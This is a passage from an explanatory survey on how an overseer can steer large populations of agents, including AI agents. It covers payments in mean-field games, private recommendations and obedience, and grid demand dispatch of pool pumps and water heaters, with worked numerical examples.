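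### Which distributions payments can reach

For one class of games, a single payment at the end is enough to produce any distribution the overseer wants. In *Steering the distribution of agents in mean-field games*, Chen, Georgiou and Pavon consider agents that move through space and incur a cost for effort, plus a terminal cost that depends on where they finish. They prove that for every target distribution, there is a terminal cost that produces an equilibrium ending at that distribution. To find it, they calculate how to move the population to the target with the least effort. The solution includes a shadow price for each final position, and agents charged that price choose the same movements themselves.

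In their example, the agents start with an average position of 1 and a variance of 4, and the target has an average of −4 and a variance of 1. If x is an agent's final position and x̄ the average, the terminal cost

g = 0.9805(x − x̄)² + 4.3679x

achieves this. The second term makes it expensive to finish far to the right, which moves the whole population left. The first makes it expensive to finish far from the average, which narrows the spread. A simulation with 20,000 agents matched the target closely.

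The theorem requires strong assumptions. An agent's drift must depend linearly on its own position, the average position and its effort, and the cost of effort must be quadratic. Random disturbances must act through the same channel as the agents' own control, so that an agent can push back against any of them. A matrix called the coupled Gramian must also meet a technical condition, which roughly ensures that the agents' efforts can move the average anywhere. The overseer must know all of these dynamics, and the agents must play the equilibrium. The theorem places no limit on the size of the payments and guarantees the target distribution only at the final moment.

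### Finding a payment rule by computer

For more general games, the overseer can improve a rule step by step if it knows how a small change in the rule shifts the equilibrium. In the two-service example, raising the charge from 0 to 0.01 lowers the fast service's share from 1 to 0.99 and the average delay from 1 to 0.9901, so the overseer should keep raising the charge. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) calculates such rates of change for games without a formula for the equilibrium.

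In the AMID algorithm, the rewards and transition probabilities depend on adjustable settings θ, which can be a list of prices or the weights of a neural network. For a given θ, AMID approximates the equilibrium by repeatedly making the agents more likely to take actions that do well against the current population distribution. Each repetition is differentiable, so the chain rule can be used to calculate how θ affects the end result, even after 400 repetitions. Standard software would store every intermediate value for this calculation, but AMID instead works backward through the repetitions one at a time. In a 25-round auction, this cut memory use from 16,960 to 826 MiB. At 50 rounds, the standard method would not run on a single H100 chip.

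Corecco and colleagues prove that a rule designed for an infinite population also works in a large finite one. The shortfall in the overseer's objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, under the same smoothness conditions as the earlier 1/√N bound on an agent's gain from deviating. Auctions are not smooth, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win, but the same rate holds for them as long as the supply doesn't run out exactly at a price that nobody bids. Adding a little randomness to the agents' choices guarantees this condition.

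In the auction experiments, a network with about 200,000 parameters set the number of goods sold in each round and the winners' payments. The simplest setting had four rounds, 100 possible bids and enough goods for 80% of the bidders, who each wanted one item. In another, the bidders' valuations changed between rounds. The hardest had five rounds, winners who could return, and an initial distribution of valuations that the network was not given. In all three, the trained network earned more than a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, and more than networks trained without slopes. With only about 100 bidders, revenue was very close to the prediction for an infinite population. The team also used AMID to set prices for places on a crowded beach to reduce congestion, a goal closer than revenue to what an overseer might want.

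AMID requires a simulator that includes the agents' goals. If the simulated goals differ from the agents' real goals, AMID will find a rule that works well for the simulated agents but may not work for the real ones.

### Temporary and permanent payments

How long an overseer has to keep paying depends on whether its target is already an equilibrium. Suppose 10,000 agents all use format A and the overseer wants them on format B. As in the earlier example of imitating agents, each format costs each of its users 1 minus the share of agents using it, so if a share b uses B, B costs 1 − b and A costs b. The overseer can promise each user of B a bonus of 0.01, plus 1 − 2b whenever b is below one half, which makes B always the better choice. If everyone believes the promise and switches at once, the overseer pays only the bonuses, 100 in total, and can then stop, because no agent gains by being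 the only one to leave B. If only a tenth of the agents switch in the first round, it owes those 1,000 agents 0.81 each, or 810 in total.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) uses payments of this kind, which compensate an agent for others who haven't yet switched to the target behaviour. It assumes very little about how agents learn beyond their being no-regret learners, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. An agent's regret is the extra amount it would have earned by using the best single strategy from the start. If total regret grows like √T over T rounds, then in games where everyone moves once per round and the target is an equilibrium without randomisation, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), up to a constant.

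The total payment can still grow like T^(3/4). Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget works against every no-regret learner, because agents whose regret can grow like √T can hold out until the money runs out. Agents that never switch back, like those in the format example, cost much less to steer.

If the target isn't an equilibrium, the overseer has to keep paying for as long as it wants the agents to stay there. If each of the 10,000 agents could gain 0.02 a round by doing something else, the overseer has to pay at least 200 a round, or 200,000 over 1,000 rounds. The agents will still move away from the target if the payments stop.

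Like most research on steering, this calculation assumes that the overseer can pay agents but not charge them. A charge of slightly more than 0.02 on the tempting action would also keep agents from taking it, so the overseer would neither pay nor collect anything. A platform that agents depend on may be able to impose such a charge, but one they can easily leave may have to pay them to stay and avoid that action.

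### Learning the agents' goals while steering them

Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, consider an overseer that knows neither the agents' reward function nor how their actions change their states. The agents repeatedly play the same game, which has H steps, S states and A actions. Before each round the overseer sets payments, which may depend on the population distribution. Afterwards it sees that distribution and the record of one randomly chosen agent, including noisy readings of that agent's rewards from the game itself. The overseer knows its own goal and a class of reward functions that contains the true one.

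The method uses payments to steer agents towards any chosen rule of behaviour, without a model of the game. In each state, it pays more for actions that the population uses less than the rule prescribes. Suppose the agents don't care which of two services they use, 80% use A, and the target is an even split. A's share is then 0.3 above its target and B's is 0.3 below. The payment is 0 for A and 0.6 for B, and the payments fall to zero as the population approaches the target. An agent that follows the target rule earns 0.18 more than the average agent, which is the sum of the squared gaps (0.3² + 0.3²). If the population stayed away from the target, the agents would build up regret, which no-regret learners can't do for long.

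The overseer still has to find out which rule to aim for. It uses the records to keep a set of all the transition probabilities that remain plausible. It then picks the rule with the highest best-case outcome across this set and pays the agents to follow it. Either the outcome is as good as hoped, or the overseer can use the new records to rule out the transition probabilities that made the rule look good. The overseer therefore needs no separate payment scheme for exploration.

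Agents need time to adjust to a new target, so the overseer changes it only when the number of observations for some combination of step, state and action has doubled. This allows at most HSA log₂T changes. With H = 10 steps, S = 4 states and A = 2 actions, the limit over T = 1,000,000 rounds is about 1,600 changes.

When agents also have goals of their own, the overseer estimates their rewards and adds payments that cancel the differences, which can be expensive. Widmer and colleagues compare their costs with a baseline that tops up every action to the highest reward the game could give. Suppose that maximum is 1, the desired action earns 0.5 and a tempting alternative earns 0.52. The baseline pays each agent 0.5 a round, or 5,000 for 10,000 agents, when 200 would be enough to close the gap between the two actions. They acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

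If each agent's regret over T rounds grows like √T, the total shortfall in the overseer's goal grows no faster than about T^(3/4), and so do the payments beyond the baseline. The bound on the average shortfall then falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The constants are also so large that, in the game with ten steps, four states and two actions, this bound stays above the largest possible shortfall until well after ten billion rounds. The paper therefore shows that an overseer can learn and steer at the same time, but not that it can do so quickly. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, but the paper has no experiments to show how fast the method works in practice.

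The proofs also require that an agent's movement between states doesn't depend on what the others do. The set of distributions the agents can produce is then fixed and convex, so a single shared rule can produce the same distribution as any mixture of individual behaviours. This means the regret of the whole population is at most the average regret of its members, and the overseer can compare the population with a fixed target. The requirement fails in the network of infected computers, where the same precautions lead to different results as more owners protect their machines, so the target changes with the population. Widmer and colleagues leave such cases to future work, although contagion is among the things an overseer would most want to control.

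### When the learning rule is unknown

A no-regret guarantee doesn't determine how agents will react to a particular payment. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) try to learn this reaction in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*. They assume that an agent's next behaviour depends only on its current behaviour and the rewards on offer. The overseer knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It can practise on simulated agents any number of times but gets only one attempt with the real ones.

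When the list of possible learning rules is short, the overseer keeps a probability for each rule and updates it as the agents react. In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt, in which both do best by hunting together but gathering alone is safer. They learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the overseer didn't know which. The table shows how often each of three steering strategies brought the agents close enough to the best outcome, and the total payments under each.

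| Strategy | True rate 0.7: success | True rate 0.7: cost | True rate 1.0: success | True rate 1.0: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Learns the rate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Steering usually failed when the overseer overestimated how fast the agents learn, whereas underestimating it only wasted money. An overseer that can't determine the agents' learning rate should therefore assume that they learn slowly.

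When the list of possible learning rules is long, the overseer spends its first rounds on payments chosen to reveal the agents' rule, then steers as if its best guess were correct. Huang and colleagues tested this on ten agents, each with one of four possible thresholds for speeding up its learning, which gives 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations. With payments chosen this way, the overseer identified the right combination almost every time within 30 rounds, while with random payments it took more than 300. But ten agents are far fewer than a mean-field population, and this overseer knows the agents' payoffs, whereas the one in Widmer and colleagues' method has to discover them. An overseer of other companies' AI agents may know neither the payoffs nor the learning rule.

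### Whether deployed AI agents learn this way

Developers usually train a language model, release it with fixed weights and replace it weeks or months later. Between releases, an agent built on the model can adapt only through what it reads or keeps in its notes. If it loses 0.02 a round by ignoring a payment, its regret after T rounds is 0.02T, so it isn't a no-regret learner.

An agent can also meet the assumption by reasoning instead of learning. Widmer and colleagues point out that agents who see the payment schedule and play its equilibrium have no regret at all. For a capable AI agent, this may be the more realistic route. The overseer would then need to publish its payments in a form the agents read before acting, and the agents would need instructions that make the payments matter to them. (Whether AI agents value payments at all is a separate problem.)

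How often the agents update matters less than what the updates optimise. A standard no-regret method that updates only once every 100 rounds has about ten times as much regret, but its average regret still tends to zero. A developer that trains its model for coding tasks has no particular reason to make it respond to one marketplace's fees. The firm running the agents does have a reason, because it pays those fees, and it can rewrite the agents' instructions or switch to another model. The no-regret assumption is therefore more plausible for firms than for individual agents, though a firm's decision may change thousands of agents at once.

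Agents that don't respond also limit what payments can achieve. If 3,000 of 10,000 agents always use format A, the others can still produce an even split, but no payment will bring more than 70% of the population to B.

Widmer and colleagues need regret to stay low over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole period, which is a stronger condition than Zhang and colleagues need. They show why using Hedge, a common learning method that favours actions with higher total past earnings. Suppose the overseer pays agents to choose action A for 500 rounds and then action B for 500. When the payment changes, A is far ahead on past earnings, and B catches up only at the very end, so the agents favour A throughout. They still have almost no regret over the full 1,000 rounds, because always choosing B would have earned no more. An overseer can check for this problem by paying a small random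 sample of agents to change their behaviour, then reversing the payment and measuring how long they take to change back.

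## Steering with information and recommendations

To steer with payments, an overseer needs either the power to charge agents or the money to reward them. An overseer that knows something the agents don't can also steer them by choosing what to tell them. For example, the operator of an online service usually learns of a fault before the users do. Economists call the choice of what to reveal, and to whom, information design.

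Suppose again that agents choose between two services. Service A now has a delay of x on a good day and x + 1 on a bad day, where x is the share of agents using it. Service B always has a delay of 1. Good and bad days are equally likely. The overseer sees which kind of day it is before the agents choose, while the agents know only the odds.

### Public signals

If the overseer says nothing, agents expect a delay of x + 1/2 on A, so they split evenly between A and B and everyone expects to wait 1. If it announces the state, everyone uses A on good days and B on bad days and still waits 1, so full disclosure does not reduce the expected delay.

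A public signal is a message that every agent receives, such as a notice on a status page. Making the signal vaguer than a full announcement doesn't shorten the expected delay here. If a signal leaves the agents believing that the day is good with probability p, they expect a delay of x + 1 − p on A, so a share p of them uses A. Everyone still expects to wait 1, whatever p is.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarises, gives a general test of whether a signal can help its sender. The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing signals, and the receivers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The test uses a curve that plots the sender's result against the belief the receivers share. A signal replaces their initial belief with one of several others that average back to it, so it helps only if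 a straight line between two points on the curve passes above the curve at the initial belief. In the example the curve is flat, so no signal helps the sender.

Giving agents more information can make them worse off. Suppose each request passes through two stages. The first route has a crowded stage, whose delay equals the share of agents using it, followed by a stage with a fixed delay of 1. The second route has the same two kinds of stage in the opposite order. Agents split evenly and each waits 1.5. An instant link, unknown to the agents, runs from the end of the first route's crowded stage to the start of the second's. If the overseer reveals the link, every agent uses both crowded stages and waits 2, and no agent can do better by switching back to either original route.

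Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study when learning of new routes can lengthen a group of drivers' own journeys, given that some drivers know more routes than others. This can happen in every network except those made of simple blocks joined end to end, where each route through a block has at least one road of its own. Few real networks look like this, so they conclude that route-guidance apps may make traffic worse.

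### Private recommendations and obedience

The overseer can also send different agents different advice. These private recommendations work only if they satisfy the obedience condition, which requires that following the advice be each agent's best choice, given what the advice reveals.

Suppose the overseer recommends A to a random 65% of agents on good days and a random 15% on bad days, and B to the rest. The agents know these percentages. Out of 1,000 agents, 650 are told to use A on a good day and 150 on a bad day, so an agent told to use A puts the chance of a good day at 650/800, or 81%. If the others obey, it expects to wait 0.74 on A, so it obeys too. An agent told to use B puts the chance of a good day at 350/1,200, or 29%. It would expect to wait 1.004 on A, so it also obeys, but by a very small margin. The average delay is 0.7725 on good days and 1.0225 on bad days, or 0.8975 overall.

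To find the best percentages, let g and b be the shares advised to use A on good and bad days. Agents advised to use B obey if

(1 − g) · g + (1 − b) · (1 + b) ≥ (1 − g) + (1 − b),

which simplifies to b(1 − b) ≥ (1 − g)². The left side of the first inequality is proportional to the delay these agents would expect on A, and the right side to their delay on B. The matching condition for agents advised to use A is b² ≤ g(1 − g), which holds easily. The average delay is 1 − ½[g(1 − g) − b²]. Its minimum under these conditions is (5 − √2)/4, at g = 1 − √2/4 and b = 1/2 − √2/4.

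| | Share on A, good day | Share on A, bad day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Full disclosure | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Best private recommendations | 64.6% | 14.6% | 0.896 |
| Planner whom agents must obey | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

The recommendations achieve about 83% of the possible improvement. They can't achieve all of it because, under the planner's shares, an agent advised to use B would put the chance of a good day at one third, expect to wait only 0.83 on A, and be tempted to switch. The overseer therefore sends more agents to A than a planner would on both kinds of day, which makes A less attractive to agents advised to use B.

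Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, a reprint of a 2017 paper, showed that well-chosen information can reduce congestion. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como credit that work with the first examples in which private information outperforms every public signal. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove a version of the revelation principle for a continuum of drivers. They show that route recommendations that drivers will choose to follow can produce any traffic flow that a more elaborate set of messages could, so the overseer needs to consider only recommendations.

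In one of their examples, road 1 takes 2 plus its share of the traffic. Road 2 takes either 1.8 + s or 1.8 − s, with equal probability, plus its own share. Silence and full disclosure both give an average travel time of 2.4 for any s up to 0.8, while the planner's optimum is 2.395 − s²/8. Private recommendations reach this optimum once s is at least 0.6. The overseer's knowledge can therefore save more time when drivers are more uncertain about road 2.

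Recommendations can always reach the optimum with two roads that are equally fast on average when empty, but they can fail with three, because a recommendation to take one road also reveals information about the others. Suppose a random delay affects road 1, and affects road 2 one and a half times as much. The planner's solution sends more traffic to road 1 when this delay is low. A driver sent to road 1 therefore infers that the delay is probably low, which makes road 2 look even better, and takes road 2 instead.

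*Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies how obedience also depends on agents' prior beliefs. Under the 65% and 15% rule, an agent that believes more than 51% of days are good will ignore advice to use B. Raising the shares to 71% and 16% keeps agents obedient even if they believe 60% of days are good, and increases the average delay only to about 0.91.

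### Correlated equilibrium in mean-field games

Obedience comes from Robert Aumann's older idea of correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a recommendation for every player from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from its own recommendation. A traffic light is the standard example.

Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, use a joint distribution over one representative agent's recommendation and the path of the population distribution, because a joint distribution over the recommendations of infinitely many players is hard to write down. In a solution, the agent has no reason to deviate from its recommended strategy, and if everyone follows their recommendations, the resulting path is the one the mediator drew. The mediator's random draw thus acts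 like a common shock. Campi and Fischer prove that correlated equilibria of large finite games approach these solutions, and that a mediator can approximately implement any such solution in a large enough finite population.

In their example, agents in one of two places want to be with the majority. Each period, an agent moves to the other place with probability 1/2, or 1/4 if it makes an effort to stay, which lowers its payoff. The mediator secretly picks a place to favour. It advises half the agents to make the effort when they are in that place and the other half to do nothing. Agents in the second half can't tell which place it picked, so effort isn't worthwhile for them. Under one of the mediator's plans, the favoured place's share of agents grows from 1/2 to 9/16 and then to 37/64.

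Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, add a weaker notion, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents decide whether to follow the mediator before they see their advice. With only two services the two notions are equivalent, because an agent that always uses A departs from its advice only when the advice is B. If no-regret learners play repeatedly, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even in games without the crowd-aversion condition that guarantees a single ordinary equilibrium. Under suitable conditions, the 1/√N bound for finite populations also holds for these equilibria.

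A mean field game may have infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria, even when its ordinary equilibrium is unique. In *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026) let a moderator choose among them by its own criterion, which may differ from the agents'. Their algorithm alternates between improving the recommendations and raising a penalty on any gain an agent could make by ignoring them. In *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games*, Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier (2023) studied a game between greenhouse-gas emitters. They found that simple recommendations cut emissions far more than the ordinary equilibrium did and closed much of the gap to the social optimum.

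That result doesn't carry over to ordinary congestion. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove that when agents already know everything relevant, and their equilibria minimise a convex function, correlated equilibria are just lotteries over the ordinary ones. In Pigou's network, for example, no advice will keep agents off the fast service. An overseer of such a population needs knowledge that the agents lack. Koessler and colleagues show that an overseer with that knowledge can design the information so that every equilibrium gives the outcome it wants.

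*Continuous-time persuasion by filtering* (2024) studies persuasion in a mean-field game, where one sender informs a large population of identical receivers who also react to each other. Their costs are quadratic, so each receiver needs to know only the population's long-run mean and, in some cases, its covariance. The solution for a single receiver then applies with these values inserted.

### When agents compare their advice

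Campi and Fischer assume that no player sees the recommendations of others. The two-service example depends on this assumption, because the proportion of agents sent to each service reveals the state. If ten agents compare their advice and conclude that the day is good whenever at least four of them were sent to A, they will be right about 96% of the time. AI agents that work for the same owner or share a log could do this very easily.

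An agent that learns the state by itself waits 0.65 on good days and 1 on bad days, an average of 0.825 instead of 0.8975. If half the population pools its advice and the other half obeys, those who pool wait 0.9125 on average and those who obey wait 0.949. Agents therefore always do better by joining the pool. Once all agents have joined, everyone knows the state and the average delay is back to 1.

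Varying the proportions at random would make them less revealing, but the scheme would still fail, because whatever the whole population learns by pooling is in effect a public signal, and in this example every public signal leaves the average at 1. A better defence is to give the same advice to every agent in a group that shares information, so that the group learns no more than a single agent would. This works if the groups are small and don't talk to each other, but the overseer has to know which agents belong to which group.

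### Keeping to the rule

The agents follow the advice because they trust the percentages, which gives the overseer a reason to cheat. While they trust the 65% and 15% rule, the overseer could send only half of them to A on good days and none on bad days, which would reduce the average delay by 0.0225 to the planner's 0.875. Once agents noticed, a fifth of those advised to use B would go to A anyway, and the average would rise to 0.90. The overseer would then want to send even fewer agents to A on good days, and agents would trust the advice "B" even less. Both sides would stop wanting to change only when the advice carried no information, at an average delay of 1. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (2025) distinguishes persuasion from "cheap talk" by commitment to a rule.

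Repeated use can give the overseer a reason to keep this commitment. The overseer loses 0.1025 on a day without trust, more than four times what it gains from a day of cheating, so an overseer that cares about the future should keep to its rule if agents can catch it cheating. A single agent sees too little to catch cheating quickly, so after each day the overseer could publish the state and the number of agents it sent to A, and let an auditor check the figures.

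Publishing past records is harmless only if one day's state does not help predict the next day's. If faults last several days, agents can infer today's state from yesterday's record. Even without a record, agents on A can infer the state from their own delay. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis study how a planner should time its disclosures when drivers learn from earlier trips.

### The cost to honesty

When the percentages are public, the overseer in this example deceives nobody, because the agents draw correct conclusions from the advice they receive. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* contrasts this kind of persuasion with models in which the principal may induce false beliefs as long as the resulting equilibrium is stable. If the percentages are secret, it is harder to say whether the overseer is deceiving the agents. An agent that reads "use B" as "B is faster for you" is wrong on every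 good day, when it waits 1 and could have waited 0.65. The rule is fair only in the sense that each agent has the same chance of being held back, as Ambrogio and colleagues also note of their road networks. A developer that builds agents to put their owners first may not want them to take such advice at face value.

An overseer could instead commit to showing all agents the same information. In *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023), the overseer does this and chooses only whether to show how uncertain a forecast is or how wrong past ones were. For the two services, equal access gives up the whole improvement of about 0.1. But the overseer gains nothing from secrecy if it can also charge for A. Suppose it announces the state and charges users of A a toll equal to the current load, as in Pigou's network. Half the agents then use A on good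 days, and none do on bad days. The average delay is 0.875, lower than any private recommendations can achieve, and agents gain nothing by sharing what they know.

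## Steering when only totals can be observed

To charge a toll that depends on current load, an overseer needs to meter the total load but not record what individual agents do. It can achieve a lot with only this information if it wants to control a total. The clearest evidence comes from electricity grids, where an operator can raise or lower the combined consumption of thousands of household devices without knowing which ones are running. But the operator must know roughly how the devices respond to its signal, and it can learn very little about unusual devices from the total.

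Grid operators must match supply and demand at every moment, which wind and solar power make harder. Pool pumps, water heaters and air conditioners can help because they can usually run a little earlier or later without their owners noticing. Using this flexibility continuously, not just in emergencies, is called demand dispatch.

### The control loop

In *Ancillary Service to the Grid Using Intelligent Deferrable Loads*, Meyn, Barooah and colleagues (2014) designed a scheme in which the grid operator broadcasts a single number, ζ, to every pool pump in a region. In a simplified version, a million pumps each use 1 kW when running. Half of them are running, for a total of 500 MW, and the operator wants 550 MW.

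1. **Signal.** The operator broadcasts ζ = 0.05.
2. **Local switching probability.** Without a signal, each pump has a 10% chance of switching on or off at its half-hourly check. The signal raises the chance of starting and lowers the chance of stopping, so idle pumps now start with probability 15% and running pumps stop with probability 5%.
3. **Population response.** About 75,000 pumps start and 25,000 stop, which leaves 550,000 running. Because the pumps choose independently, this number typically varies by only about 300.
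4. **Measured total.** The operator reads a total of about 550 MW, but not which pumps are using it.
5. **Correction.** The operator compares the total with the target and chooses the next signal. Here ζ = 0.01 is enough to hold the total steady.

If yₜ is the share of pumps running, the whole population follows the equation

yₜ₊₁ = 0.8yₜ + 0.1 + ζₜ.

The operator doesn't need to get this equation exactly right. If a fifth of the pumps ignore the signal, the first broadcast produces only 540 MW, and the operator can respond to the shortfall without knowing its cause. Meyn and colleagues set the signal to

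ζₜ = 20eₜ + 4(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ),

where eₜ is the gap between the requested and the measured change in the share of pumps running. The first term reacts to the current gap. The second keeps changing until the gap closes, so the signal ends up at whatever level the population needs. (The numbers 20 and 4 suit their full model, where ζ has a different scale.)

In the full model, a pump's switching probability also depends on how long it has been on or off, since a pool needs a certain amount of cleaning each day. To derive the rule, Meyn and colleagues start with the pump's normal behaviour, p₀, and balance the grid's needs against the cost of departing from it. Over a fixed period, the best compromise gives each possible schedule x the probability

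p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(ζ × time spent running).

A positive signal therefore makes schedules with more running time more likely, but schedules that never normally occur still have probability zero. The long-run share of pumps running rises almost linearly with ζ for moderate signals and levels off at about 90%.

In a simulation of a million pumps that normally ran for 12 hours a day, their total power use could follow requests to rise or fall by up to 500 MW. It could not follow larger requests, and the errors continued for a while after the requests became feasible again because the sum of past errors had grown too large. Capping the requests solved this.

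Controlling the total well did not guarantee good service for each owner. Average cleaning times stayed close to their targets, but over four days some pools got too little cleaning and others too much. To prevent this, a pump can ignore the signal when its own cleaning time is too far from its target. Chen, Bušić and Meyn (2015) simulated such a rule in *State Estimation for the Individual and the Population in Mean Field Control* and found that fewer than 0.5% of pumps were ignoring the signal at any time, with almost no effect on the total.

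### Why the devices choose at random

If every idle pump started whenever ζ was positive, the operator would ask for 50 MW and get 500 MW, then send a negative signal and lose all of it. The same swing occurs when agents all react at once to a published load. If the pumps instead start at random, the operator can start 15% of the idle ones without choosing which ones.

Synchronised switching also happens in practice. The University of Vermont's *Packetized energy management* (2023), a final report to the US Department of Energy, describes data from 2,329 water heaters, some of them in an older load-control programme. The utility forced the enrolled heaters off from about 3 to 6 pm, and they all came back on together. Such a rebound can create a new peak in demand just after the one the utility wanted to avoid.

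Staggered timing also helps. In the pool simulation, each pump checked the signal every half hour, but a different twelfth of the pumps did so every two and a half minutes, so the operator could adjust the total much more often than any one pump could switch. However, Granitsas, Hiskens and Mathieu found in *Nonlinear Behavior in High-Frequency Aggregate Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* that commands that switch devices too rapidly can cause undesirable behaviour in the population as a whole.

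### Heaters that work out their own response

Another approach has each device solve a small optimisation problem. Kizilkale, Salhab and Malhamé (2018), in *An integral control formulation of Mean-field game based large scale coordination*, apply it to electric space heaters. The operator wants to change the average temperature of many homes, in effect using them as a battery. Sending the target temperature to every home would be wasteful. If the target were 20°C, homes at 18°C would heat up while homes at 23°C cooled down, partly cancelling each other out. Instead, each heater minimises the long-run total of

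½qₜ(x − z)² + ½q₀(x − x₀)² + ½ru².

Here x is the home's temperature, x₀ is its starting temperature, and u is the heating or cooling effort needed to move away from x₀. The first term pulls the home towards z, the lowest or highest temperature that customers have agreed to, and the other two terms oppose that pull. The pressure qₜ builds up while the average misses its target, then settles at a level that keeps the average on target. Each home moves only part of the way to z. The operator has to choose feasible targets, because otherwise the pressure may never settle and can grow without limit.

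This is a mean-field game in which the designer wrote the agents' cost function. Kizilkale and Malhamé developed a similar method for water heaters in *Collective Target Tracking Mean Field Control for Markovian Jump-Driven Models*. Malhamé (2018) lists its practical benefits: the devices compute their own controls, need little communication and can enforce comfort and safety limits locally.

### Field trials

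Trials in Vermont used a related scheme in which the devices send the messages. A water heater requests a "packet" of energy from a server, such as five minutes at 4.5 kW, and sends requests more often as its water cools. The server accepts a request if the fleet's total is below its target and refuses it otherwise. It receives individual requests but doesn't keep track of each heater's state or location. If the water gets too cold, the heater turns on without waiting for approval. Desrochers, Hines and colleagues describe the first deployment in *Real-world, Full-scale Validation of Power Balancing Services from Packetized Virtual Batteries*.

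Researchers controlled air conditioners in about 100 Texas homes and added simulated units to enlarge the fleet, according to the University of Michigan's *Home AC units can balance the electrical grid without impacting comfort* (2025). The target changed every two seconds during four one-hour tests.

| Trial | Devices | Control of the total | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desrochers and colleagues, 2018 | 82 water heaters | Shifted use to cheaper hours and cut it at peak times | 97% of 32 survey respondents satisfied |
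| University of Vermont, 2019 | 156 water heaters, 2 batteries | Error below 5% of the reserve target | Water stayed within 10°F of the set point |
| University of Vermont, 2021 | 208 devices | Performance score of at least 89%, with 75% required | Not reported |
| University of Michigan | About 100 homes, plus simulated units | Score well above industry thresholds | Homes stayed within 1.6°F of the set point, and overrides were rare |

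These results are good, but the fleets were small and the formal tests lasted a few hours at most. Evidence for larger fleets comes mainly from simulations. In one, Desrochers and colleagues found that 5,000 water heaters could provide almost 2.5 MW of flexibility in either direction. EnergyHub, which acquired the Vermont project's spin-off in 2021, has since run trials with three US utilities. St. John reports in *Fine-tuning how homes can help the grid as 'virtual power plants'* that these trials involved thousands of thermostats and other devices, though the data are the company's own.

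### What a total reveals about the distribution

An operator may also want to know the distribution behind the total. For example, if most water heaters are nearly cold, they can't stay off for much longer. Chen and colleagues estimate the distribution with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly. The filter uses the known switching rule to predict the next distribution and the total it implies. It then uses the difference between the predicted and measured totals to correct the distribution.

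The operator may need only a few measurements. In a simulation of 300,000 pumps, it read the consumption of only 300 at each step, chosen at random. When it acted directly on these noisy readings, its signal was erratic and the pumps switched too often. With the filter, the total followed its target almost perfectly, even though the population contained nine kinds of pump and the filter's model allowed for only two. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of readings rather than the share of the population they covered, so a larger population doesn't need more readings.

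Some differences between populations never affect the total. Suppose half the pumps in one population have just started and the other half have just stopped, while in a second population half have been running for ten hours and the other half have been idle for ten hours. If pumps start and stop according to the same probabilities and the signal stays constant, as many pumps start as stop in both populations. The total therefore stays at one half forever, and Chen and colleagues prove that no filter can use it to tell such populations apart. The difference matters to the operator because many pumps in the second population are ready to switch and almost none in the first are.

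A filter can also hide differences between groups. When Chen and colleagues mixed pumps that ran 8 hours a day with pumps that ran 12, but gave the filter a single averaged model, the filter's estimate of average service quality fell between the true values for the two groups.

### Coin-flippers and fixed types

Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 AI agents use a shared service each day. Each agent might have a 50% chance of using it, or half might always use it and half never. In the first case, a small incentive that raises each agent's chance to 55% would increase the total to about 5,500, while in the second case the same incentive would change nothing.

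If nothing else affected the total, an overseer could tell the populations apart by watching it over several days. The coin-flippers' total would typically vary by about 50 from day to day, while the other population's would stay at exactly 5,000. But outside events, such as changes in the agents' workload, would mask this difference if they moved both totals by about 200 a day.

Varying the incentive deliberately gives a clearer answer. The overseer could offer it on ten randomly chosen days out of twenty, so that it doesn't coincide with a pattern such as a weekly cycle, and compare the average totals with and without it. If daily totals have a standard deviation of 200, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 90, so a response of 500 would be obvious. An incentive one-fifth as strong would disturb the population less but would need 25 times as many days for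 an equally clear result.

A varying signal also makes it possible to learn more about the distribution of pool pumps from their total. The distribution in Chen and colleagues' model has 96 components. They calculated that about 23 independent combinations of these could be determined from the total under a constant signal and about 40 under a typical varying one, although these counts depend on numerical precision.

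The test measures only the average response. If the total rises by 200 among 10,000 agents, it could be that 40% of them are coin-flippers whose chance rose from 50% to 55% while the rest are fixed, or that every agent's chance rose from 50% to 52%. A much stronger incentive could separate these cases. If the fixed agents are evenly split, the first population can't go above 70%, while the second might reach 100%. Small variations in the incentive therefore don't show how far the total can rise.

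Sometimes a different total is easier to collect. The number of agents that used the service on both of two consecutive days would be about 2,500 for coin-flippers and 5,000 for fixed types. Each agent could anonymously report whether it used the service on both days if it remembered what it did the day before.

### Why rare behaviour stays hidden

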